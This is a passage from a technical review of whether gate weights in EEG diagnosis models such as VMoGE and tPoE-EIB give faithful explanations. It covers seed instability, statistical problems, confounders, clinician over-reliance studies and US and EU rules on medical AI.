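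| 42 | POz, CP2, PO4, P8, TP8 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| 2025 | T8, O2, TP8, AF3, F3 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| 3407 | CP2, O1, TP7, AF4, F3 | close to 1.0 | close to 1.0 |

The top-five lists from any two seeds share only one channel, and no channel appears in all three lists. Two random sets of five channels out of 58 would share 0.4 channels on average. A researcher who had trained only the first model might have emphasized the back of the head, while one who had trained only the second would have emphasized frontal electrodes as well. The regression may have added to the instability, because a linear classifier can distribute its weights among correlated gate values in many ways.

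The time gate doesn't have this complication, but it was also unstable. Its average was higher for Alzheimer's patients with the first seed, slightly lower with the second, and not significantly different with the third. The p-value for the first seed was below 10⁻²², but it doesn't account for how the result could change if the model were trained again. The test set also contained many segments from each person, which makes p-values too small if the test treats the segments as independent.

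Some group patterns persisted across retraining. Averaged over the three seeds, the channels that differed most between the groups had gate values 0.13 to 0.23 lower in Alzheimer's patients than in controls. Gate values at several pairs of frontal and parietal electrodes rose and fell together in controls but moved in opposite directions in patients. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a distributed pattern consistent with diffuse disruption in Alzheimer's disease. Its persistence makes it more credible than any list of top channels, although three runs on one private cohort are still limited evidence.

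### Removing one penalty

The choice of penalties can matter as much as the seed. For depression, Wang and colleagues removed tPoE-EIB's three penalties one at a time and measured the insertion-deletion gap, which is positive when the gate ranks inputs better than a random order. The information penalty in the last row limits how much information the experts can pass to the classifier.

| Version of the depression model | Balanced accuracy | Time gap | Channel gap |
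|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 58.8% | 0.148 | 0.104 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 59.2% | 0.151 | −0.113 |
| Without the stability penalty | 60.1% | 0.244 | −0.158 |
| Without the information penalty | 59.4% | 0.240 | −0.190 |

Removing any one penalty changed the channel gate's ranking of electrodes from better than chance to worse than chance. Accuracy hardly changed, and even rose slightly. A researcher who chose the penalties by accuracy alone would have dropped the stability penalty and obtained a channel ranking that would have been better if reversed. But dropping that penalty would have improved the time ranking, so no version was best for both gates.

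On TUAB, the dataset of normal and abnormal recordings, removing a penalty barely affected the channel gap, which stayed between 0.051 and 0.061. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties matter more when a model has many channels. The depression model used 63 channels and the TUAB model used 16. Their explanation is plausible, but the depression model was also much closer to chance. A weak classifier may easily change what it relies on, because none of the options works very well. The version without the information penalty also replaced the product of experts with a classifier that takes both summaries directly as input, so removing the penalty may not have caused all of that change.

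### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many models can fit the same data about equally well for different reasons, which machine-learning researchers call the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, two of images and three of tabular measurements. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the units that dropout randomly switches off, or all three.

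Among models with nearly the best accuracy, they then compared pairs that gave the same answer for the same input and counted how many of the most important features the two explanations shared. Changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap on the tabular data, while the source of randomness mattered less on the images. For up to about half of the test images in the harder image dataset, at least two of the nearly equivalent models also gave different labels.

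None of these networks had expert gates, but every retrained EEG model also starts from new weights unless the researchers keep the initial weights fixed. The attribution methods that could be used to check gates also vary with the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites evidence of this for integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. Two features can be so similar that training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. No method can then rank every feature without ties, represent each model faithfully and give the same order after retraining. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

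EEG has many features of this kind, such as the signals at neighbouring electrodes. A gate that ranks O1 above O2 in one training run and below it in the next may be faithful both times, because each model may use a different electrode. Retraining a network doesn't change the disease, so instability is a much stronger objection to a claim about the disease than to a claim about one model.

Predictions can be unstable in EEG as well. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) reports on five types of network, each trained with five seeds to recognise which vowel a person had heard. Within each type, the seeds' average accuracies differed by at most a few percentage points, but two seeds typically gave the same answer on only 6% to 25% of trials. This disagreement is unsurprising because the models decoded very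 little, but it suggests caution about explaining individual predictions from classifiers that barely beat chance.

### When the gate contains the answer

The logistic regression on the 58 channel gate values distinguished Alzheimer's patients from controls with a balanced accuracy of 88.8% to 97.9%, depending on the seed, while the complete model averaged 77.4%. Wang and colleagues interpret the regression result as a sign that the gate contains information about the disease, even though the information penalty limits how much of it reaches the classifier. A less favorable possibility is that the gate itself classifies the subjects and passes the result on through the pattern of its weights.

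*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen in models where a selector chooses parts of the input and a predictor receives only those parts. L2X, a method that trains the two together, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. One pixel is not enough to tell a 3 from an 8. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

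Jethani and colleagues tested for such codes by training a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels. The selector could not influence this training, so the evaluator had no code to learn. The evaluator was 11.4% accurate on the pixels that L2X had selected, close to guessing among ten digits. For chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, accuracy was 75.0% with L2X's own predictor but 54.0% with the evaluator.

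A sparsity penalty can encourage this behaviour. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature. The choice of feature can encode the class, which incurs a smaller penalty than selecting all the features that are evidence for it. They also prove that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In an EEG model, for example, alpha activity might determine whether the gate selects frontal or parietal channels. The map would then highlight those channels without showing alpha's role.

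The gates in tPoE-EIB are continuous, and its experts receive weighted averages of features instead of the gate values. The gate could still pass a code to the experts through the overall size of these averages. If each electrode's features included a constant part that identified the electrode, the averages would also show which electrodes had received more weight.

However, the regression shows only that the gate values contain information about the diagnosis, not that the classifier uses a code. Gate values can differ between the groups without one. For example, if the gate opens wherever there are slow waves, its values would reveal the diagnosis because patients have more slow waves, even if the classifier relied entirely on the waves themselves.

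Its reported accuracy may also be too high. Wang and colleagues do not state how they split the recordings into training and test sets for the regression. If both sets contained segments from the same person, the regression could have learned to recognise people instead of the disease.

Their results for TUAB make this a realistic concern. A classifier given only the channel gate values could identify which participant a recording came from in 30.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% by chance. Without the information penalty, the figure was 43.1%. Participants could be identified in 21.1% of cases from the 64 numbers that the final classifier receives, but in only 1.1% from its output. A normal-or-abnormal output contains too little information to distinguish some 250 people, so the 1.1% figure is weak evidence that identity did not influence the decision.

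Researchers could test whether a gate encodes the diagnosis in its values, rather than just selecting informative features, by applying a patient's gate values to a control's features. If the prediction changed to Alzheimer's disease, the gate pattern would encode at least part of the diagnosis. They could also follow Jethani and colleagues by training a separate classifier on features with random gate values, then giving it the features that the real gate selected. ROAR cannot detect such a code because the retrained model can learn it from the pattern of missing inputs.

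Jethani and colleagues build the same protection into training. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor learns only from random selections, so it cannot learn a code from the selector's choices. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% with the separate evaluator. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, whose predictor is trained in the same way as the evaluator, but the contrast with L2X's 11.4% is too large to dismiss. An EEG model could use this method by training its experts with random gate values.

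### Several seeds and open choices

The simplest remedy for instability is to train the model several times and report how much the gate weights vary. Apicella and colleagues recommend giving the standard deviation across models or the share of models in which each feature ranks near the top. For the three Alzheimer's models above, the second measure would show that no channel was in the top five in all three. They also advise treating a case as uncertain when good models disagree on it, instead of giving a single prediction and explanation.

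Caraker and colleagues estimate how many models a reliable comparison needs. If the difference between two features' scores has an average of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across training runs, the number is about

$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

rounded up. Suppose delta's average gate weight exceeds theta's by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Eleven models would be enough to establish the order with reasonable confidence. If the difference were 0.02, the number would rise to 68. Training that many gates is affordable when the backbone is frozen, as in tPoE-EIB, but it may be expensive for larger models.

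Averaged weights describe the whole set of models, so they may not explain a prediction from the one a hospital uses. The hospital could run all the models and average their predictions, and then the spread of their weights would be part of the explanation. If it uses only one, a report should include that model's weights and how much the weights varied across the others.

Researchers should report penalties as openly as random seeds. They should publish the strength of each penalty, the gate's starting values, and the results with each penalty weakened or removed. For a load-balancing penalty, they should include a version with no penalty, which may work well with only four experts. They should also finalize the settings before anyone looks at the map, because a team that adjusts the penalties until the map matches the textbook can't cite that match as evidence.

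## What clinicians can conclude from gate weights

Researchers usually defend a gate by pointing out that its weights agree with known physiology. Ding and colleagues, for example, describe VMoGE's patterns as aligned with the known neuropathology of Alzheimer's disease. Such agreement means less if different weights would also have been judged to agree, and two versions of their paper suggest that they would have been. When the model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, the gate gives more weight to delta and beta in one version and to delta and theta in the other, yet both versions conclude that the weights match the slowing of the EEG in Alzheimer's disease. The single-band results are identical in the two versions, so the change probably corrects a misdescribed plot, but the interpretation did not change with it.

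### VMoGE's correlations with cognition and age

Ding and colleagues' most specific evidence is four correlations between band weights and age or MMSE score. With four bands, three comparisons and two variables, they could have run 24 tests. If they ran all 24, they would expect about 1.2 to reach p < 0.05 by chance, compared with the four that did.

The 24 tests are not independent. If they were, chance would produce four or more such results about 3% of the time, which would be mildly encouraging. But because the four weights sum to one, the negative correlation between delta's weight and MMSE score and the positive one for beta may be a single finding counted twice.

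None of the four results remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the 24 tests, giving 0.0021. The smallest p-value, 0.0226, is more than ten times that. It would not be significant even if Ding and colleagues had run only the four tests they list as significant, because the threshold would then be 0.0125.

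The p-values also raise a question about the data. The p-value of an ordinary correlation depends on the coefficient $r$ and the number of data points $n$ through

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

All four reported pairs of $r$ and $p$ are consistent with $n = 46$, but the healthy and Alzheimer's groups together contain 65 people, and the two dementia groups contain 59. Ding and colleagues don't explain the difference. The smallest group, frontotemporal dementia, has 23 people, so they may have cut each group to 23, but this is a guess. With 46 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the strongest correlation runs from about −0.57 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or almost absent. If the same coefficient held for all 65 people, its p-value would be about 0.006, still above the corrected significance threshold.

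The MMSE correlations have a more basic problem, which is that MMSE score is close to a second label for the diagnosis in the pooled data. The two have a correlation of about 0.88. *A Dataset of Scalp EEG Recordings of Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* (Miltiadous, Tzimourta and colleagues, 2023), which describes the public dataset, reports an average score of 30 for the healthy participants. Since 30 is the maximum, practically all of them must have scored 30. The Alzheimer's patients averaged 17.75, with a standard deviation of 4.5.

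Suppose the delta weight is unrelated to MMSE score among patients and merely tends to be higher in patients than in healthy people. The pooled correlation is then the product of two others:

$$r_{\text{weight, MMSE}} = r_{\text{weight, diagnosis}} \times r_{\text{diagnosis, MMSE}}$$

A correlation of only 0.38 between the weight and the diagnosis would be enough to produce the reported correlation of 0.336 (ignoring the sign). That corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups, which would be unremarkable in a model trained to tell them apart. The reported correlation could therefore exist even if the weight were unrelated to severity among patients with dementia.

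An analysis of the patients alone would avoid this problem. The closest published result is the comparison between the two dementias, where MMSE scores vary within both groups. Ding and colleagues list no significant MMSE correlation for that comparison, but this is weak evidence against a relation with severity because the samples are small. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 people, but the dataset has 36 Alzheimer's patients.

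Differences in diagnosis do not fully explain the age correlations. The average ages were 66.4 years for Alzheimer's disease, 63.6 for frontotemporal dementia and 67.9 for the healthy group. Even if beta's weight separated the two dementias perfectly, their age difference would produce a correlation of only about 0.17 in magnitude, whereas Ding and colleagues found −0.313. These results need to be replicated in new participants before anyone proposes beta weights as a marker of early-onset dementia.

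### Regional predictions fixed in advance

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues chose a regional pattern from the clinical literature for five of their six tasks before examining the channel gates of tPoE-EIB. They then averaged the gate values by scalp region and repeated the test on three training runs. The table also gives the channel gap from the insertion-deletion test and the balanced accuracy of the best other model in their main comparison.

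| Task | Predicted gate pattern | Effect size (mean ± SD) | Result | Channel gap | Accuracy, tPoE-EIB / best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | Higher at parietal and occipital sites than frontal | 1.75 ± 0.37 | Supported | 0.061 | 80.7% / 79.4% |
| Depression | Higher at the front than the back | 2.06 ± 1.36 | Supported | 0.104 | 58.8% / 65.7% |
| Cerebrovascular disease | Larger left–right difference in patients | 4.92 ± 2.67 | Supported | −0.040 | 58.0% / 64.2% |
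| Seizures | Higher at temporal and frontal sites than central and parietal | −0.41 ± 0.19 | Rejected | −0.010 | 76.4% / 74.2% |
| Alzheimer's staging | Higher at the back than the front | −6.54 ± 4.46 | Rejected | −0.172 | 38.5% / 38.5% |

Each result held in all three runs. The model had the best accuracy for seizures and tied for the best on Alzheimer's staging, although its gates contradicted the textbook on both. For depression and cerebrovascular disease, its gates matched the prediction, but another model was six to seven percentage points more accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that clinical alignment and accuracy are separate properties, and the table supports this conclusion.

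Some of the supported predictions tested more than others. For abnormal EEG, the prediction was that the gate would favour the back of the head, because many disorders disrupt the posterior dominant rhythm, the alpha rhythm found there. The gate did favour that area, but in normal and abnormal recordings alike. Among correctly classified recordings, the abnormal ones had about twice the gate values of the normal ones in every region, so much of the difference between the classes was in the gate's overall level, which the regional prediction did not address.

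The depression prediction came from research on frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference between the left and right sides of the forehead. Comparing the front of the head with the back does not test this. Frontal gate values were similar in depressed people and controls. The groups differed most at parietal sites, where the averages were 0.62 and 0.34 for correctly classified recordings. For one training run, Wang and colleagues describe the average depression gate as peaking at the back of the head, which is hard to reconcile with the result in the table.

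In cerebrovascular disease, slowing often appears on the side of the damage. Wang and colleagues compared the two sides with a lateralisation index, $(L-R)/(L+R)$, where $L$ and $R$ are the gate values on the left and right. Patients had larger differences than controls, in either direction, but the test did not show that each patient's gate value was higher on the side of the lesion, which would require a comparison with brain scans. The p-value also probably overstates the evidence, because it was calculated from 1,384 windows of patients' EEG and 413 windows from controls, in a cohort of only 83 people.

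A sixth task, classifying EEG events, had no single predicted region, but it still provides a check because one of its classes is eye movement, whose source is known. For eye movements, the gate was highest at the front of the head, as expected, at 0.78 compared with 0.46 to 0.74 elsewhere. But the channel gap for the whole task was about zero, so the gate ranked channels no better than random across all event types.

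### How much agreement proves

Agreement with physiology is weak evidence that a gate is faithful. Suppose a faithful gate would match a textbook prediction only 70% of the time, because an accurate model can use patterns that the textbook doesn't emphasise. Suppose an unfaithful gate would match 50% of the time, since the front either exceeds the back or it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking that the gate is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful should raise the probability of faithfulness to only 58% after a match, and lower it to 38% after a mismatch.

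These percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning holds whenever faithful and unfaithful gates are almost equally likely to match. An unfaithful gate may well match more than half the time, because a pretrained backbone may produce distinctive features wherever the EEG is strongest, and a gate could favour those channels whether or not the classifier uses them. Repeating the test on three training runs helps less than it seems to, because all three share the same backbone and recordings.

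For cerebrovascular disease, the gate matched the prediction but the channel gap was slightly negative, so there is little evidence that the gate was faithful. In the other four tasks, the sign of the channel gap agreed with the clinical test, although the gap for seizures was close to zero. Plausible gates may therefore be somewhat more faithful on average, but five tasks are too few to establish this.

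Gate weights can also accurately reflect how a model works and still not match clinical expectations. For example, the seizure dataset contains many kinds of seizure, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model found a more general solution than the one they predicted for seizures that start in one place. For Alzheimer's staging, the negative channel gap is much better evidence against the gate than the mismatch with textbook findings, because the gap comes from changing the model's input.

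### Age, drugs, muscles and machines

Even a faithful weight can mislead a clinician if the model has learned something other than the disease. The philosophical paper *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a model that learned pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of its training data, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor who acted on it might send a vulnerable patient home.

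Age could have a similar effect in EEG models, because the alpha rhythm slows somewhat in healthy ageing. The groups in the public dementia dataset have similar average ages, which limits the problem there. Ding and colleagues give an average age of 78.0 for the Alzheimer's patients in the Taipei cohort but no separate figure for the 15 people without dementia. If those people were younger, the gate could favour slow rhythms partly because of age.

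Medication is harder to exclude as an explanation for the weight on beta. Miltiadous and colleagues report diagnosis, age, MMSE score and duration of disease, but not which drugs participants took. Patients with dementia often take drugs that healthy volunteers do not, including sedatives and drugs that act on acetylcholine, and both can change the EEG. Anyone who wants to interpret the weight as a sign of disease needs a record of these drugs.

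Muscle activity mainly affects the higher frequencies, including much of VMoGE's wide beta band. Miltiadous and colleagues used software to identify and remove components that looked like eye or jaw artifacts. Automatic cleaning reduces contamination, but it can leave some muscle activity behind or remove some brain activity. If patients' recordings needed more cleaning than controls', the cleaning itself could create a difference in beta between the groups.

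Recording length is a less obvious confounder. In the public dataset, healthy participants' recordings lasted between 12.5 and 16.5 minutes, while Alzheimer's patients' lasted between 5.1 and 21.3 minutes. Ding and colleagues padded the data with zeros so that every participant had the same number of segments. Unless the model ignores these zeros, it could use their number to identify unusually short or long recordings, which came from patients. Nobody has shown that VMoGE does this. Researchers could test for it by cutting every recording to five minutes and checking whether the model's accuracy and gate weights change.

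Differences between sites and machines matter most when researchers pool data. The public dementia dataset comes from one hospital and one type of EEG device, so the model can't use the machine to tell patients from controls, but the weights might look different at another hospital. Wang and colleagues' depression cohort combines recordings from two EEG systems. They kept the 63 channels that both systems share, but the amplifiers and electrodes may still leave recognisable traces. If one system recorded more of the patients, a gate could learn to recognise the equipment. Wang and colleagues advise caution with results from their private cohorts because they did not formally check for confounding by site or demographics.

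Researchers can check for several of these problems by trying to predict age, medication or recording system from the gate weights of healthy participants alone. Success would show which comparisons need matched groups, though it would not prove that the classifier uses the confounder. Suppressor variables require a separate check because they do not have to differ between the groups.

### Finding biomarkers

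A biomarker is a measurable property of a patient, so a gate weight can at most suggest one. To do so, the weight must be faithful and persist when researchers retrain the model. The band or region it highlights must also differ between patients and controls when researchers measure it directly, after allowing for age, drugs and recording conditions. A marker of severity must also vary among patients. The result should hold in a new cohort.

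Most of this evidence doesn't involve the gate. If delta power tracks cognitive decline, researchers can show this by measuring delta power, and any laboratory can repeat the measurement without VMoGE. The gate is useful earlier, when researchers are choosing which of many measurements to test. Errors in the gate weights are tolerable at that stage, provided that researchers test the chosen measurements on new data.

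*The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, a study that showed model explanations to clinicians, found the explanations insufficient for understanding how seizures arise. It warns that machine-learning research is prone to confirmation bias and recommends that, where the physiology is unknown, researchers repeatedly try to refute a model instead of collecting explanations that support it. For VMoGE, this would mean looking for people in whom the slow-wave explanation should fail, such as healthy people who are drowsy.

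### Checking a single diagnosis

A clinician with a patient's recording and a model's diagnosis wants to know whether the model based its answer on something sensible. Gate weights can show this only if they are faithful for that recording, not just on average over the test set, and lead to something the clinician can inspect.

*Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, a review, describes how gradient methods could help clinicians check predictions for patients in a coma. These methods highlight the parts of the signal that influence the prediction, so a clinician could check whether those parts contain meaningful EEG features or artifacts. The review notes that some of the patterns that mattered to the networks resemble those that experts use, such as a suppressed background in patients with poor outcomes. This resemblance shows only that the explanations are plausible,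 but the clinician at least has a specific segment of the recording to examine.

VMoGE's band weights do not identify which feature of the EEG they reflect. A weight of 0.61 on delta is compatible with slow brain waves, eye movements or a slow drift at one electrode, and it applies to the whole input. The clinician has to search the recording for an explanation and will often find one, because most recordings contain some delta activity.

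The time gates of tPoE-EIB are more suitable because they point to particular moments and passed the insertion-deletion test on all six tasks. Wang and colleagues show nine recordings in which the time gate concentrated on the event that experts had marked. All nine were correctly classified, so they don't show where the gate points when the model is wrong, which matters more to a clinician deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. Passing the test on average also doesn't guarantee that the gate is right about any one patient.

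### Catching a model's errors

Gate weights could help clinicians catch errors if they differed between correct and incorrect predictions. In Wang and colleagues' seizure model, gate values in all regions were markedly higher for misclassified windows than for correctly classified ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gate opens too widely when a recording is ambiguous, in which case high gate values would be a useful warning.

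The gate opened more widely for real seizures, with regional averages of about 0.18 to 0.28, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for other windows. A high value may therefore mean mainly that the window resembles a seizure, which the clinician already knows from the prediction. To be useful, gate values have to differ between correct and incorrect predictions of the same class, for example between true seizures and false alarms.

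The same problem affects the other tasks. For abnormal EEG, depression and cerebrovascular disease, correctly classified recordings had higher gate values in the expected region than misclassified ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for depression and cerebrovascular disease, this is partly because there were more patients than controls and the model classified patients more accurately. In Alzheimer's staging, the model was wrong more often than right, but gate values were nearly identical for correct and incorrect classifications, so clinicians could not have used them to detect errors.

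### Experiments with clinicians

A warning sign helps only if clinicians respond to it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) and The Hospitalist describe the design. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Of the participants, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 without.

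Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that some of these explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation may therefore fail to protect the patient even when it correctly shows the model's mistake.

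Clinicians often follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built confidence before the errors began, so the drop may be larger than in ordinary practice.

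Newer studies show the same pattern, though its strength varies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the support system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In earlier work by Küper and colleagues, which the pilot study cites as a contrast, 223 dermatologists relied on AI advice less overall and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Specialists doing a familiar task may therefore be better at rejecting wrong advice.

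It is less clear whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and then to 88.5% with a map of the image regions that influenced the model. The second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated explanations as understandable and trustworthy, but such ratings cannot show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

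Some results are more favourable. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 when shown with an explanation and by 0.056 when shown alone. Correct predictions raised confidence more with an explanation than without one. Both differences are desirable, but the standard errors were large. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when they found an explanation highly reassuring.

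None of these experiments used EEG gate weights, but they suggest that the effect depends on the task, the users and the explanation, so a developer needs to test a gate before claiming that it helps clinicians. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested clinicians with deliberately false explanations, made by shuffling the links between patients' features and their contributions to the recommended dose. An EEG study could adapt this design by having neurologists diagnose the same patients with real gate weights, shuffled weights or no weights. If shuffled weights raised their confidence as much as real ones, the display would be persuasive without being informative.

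A study of how gate weights affect clinicians' decisions must include cases in which the model is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, an October 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the clinician's final decision. Researchers can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's answer. Average accuracy can hide these errors.

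### Trust and the dispute over explanations

Developers also use explanations to persuade clinicians to adopt a model. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*, a 2025 review, observes that clinicians have limited trust in deep-learning models whose logic departs from neurophysiology. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* (2026) calls for explanations that align with accepted medical reasoning. These wishes are understandable, but they reward plausibility. A developer could satisfy them with a gate that always favours slow rhythms in suspected Alzheimer's disease, regardless of how the model reaches its answer.

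The best-known case against relying on explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They argue that current methods cannot reliably justify decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show which part of the input affected a model's output, but not what the model detected there, and people tend to assume it detected what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation of a model's performance and oppose requiring explanations for clinical use, though they see a role for explanation methods in developing and auditing models.

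Their objection applies directly to gate weights. The label "delta" identifies only the frequency band of the evidence, and a neurologist who expects slowing will assume that the model detected it. A band label is even less specific than a heat map, which at least marks a place in the image.

Defenders of explanation can answer with the asthma example. Validation on more data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because patients with asthma did die less often there. Someone had to learn that the model used asthma and realise why the association would not hold if doctors acted on it. A model can perform well on average and still contain a dangerous rule, which validation reveals only if the test data include patients for whom the rule fails.

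This seems a good argument for faithful, specific explanations, but it offers little support for gate weights. The doctor can reject the asthma rule because the explanation includes asthma. If the same model had shown only a weight of 0.6 on a "medical history" expert, nobody would have noticed anything wrong. The two sides may disagree less about EEG gates than about explanation in general. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods provide reliable explanations for individual patients, which the defenders' example requires.

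Clinicians can rely on other evidence in the meantime. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for doctors, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients, how they defined the diagnosis, how the tool performs on outcomes that matter and what happens when it is wrong. None of the questions is about explaining a single prediction. VMoGE would do poorly on several of them regardless of its gate weights, because both its cohorts are small and a dementia clinic sees many patients who are neither healthy nor clearly demented.

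### What regulators require

In its coverage of Jabbour and colleagues' study, Clinical Lab Products described US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance as calling for model logic that is transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. The legal position is more complicated for EEG classifiers.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse a medical image or a signal from equipment such as an EEG machine. A model that diagnoses dementia from EEG fails the second condition, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt it. The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but both conditions are in the statute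 and still apply.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding transparency principles for AI software that counts as a medical device. The principles encourage developers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers describe the model, its data and its known limitations in the labelling. Neither document includes a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

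The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

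The original Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the duties do not yet apply when a hospital uses an EEG classifier in December 2026.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI. It covers specific uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about credit or access to public benefits, but generally not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it need not describe the model's internal workings.

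None of these rules explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it passes a test on the model. Articles 13 and 14 come closest, because a misleading display makes it hard for users to interpret an output correctly, but the Act does not specify how a developer should show that a display is accurate. US and EU law also prohibit misleading claims about medical devices. A company that advertised gate weights as the reasons for a diagnosis, without evidence from interventions on the model, might therefore have to defend that claim even though no rule required it to offer an explanation.
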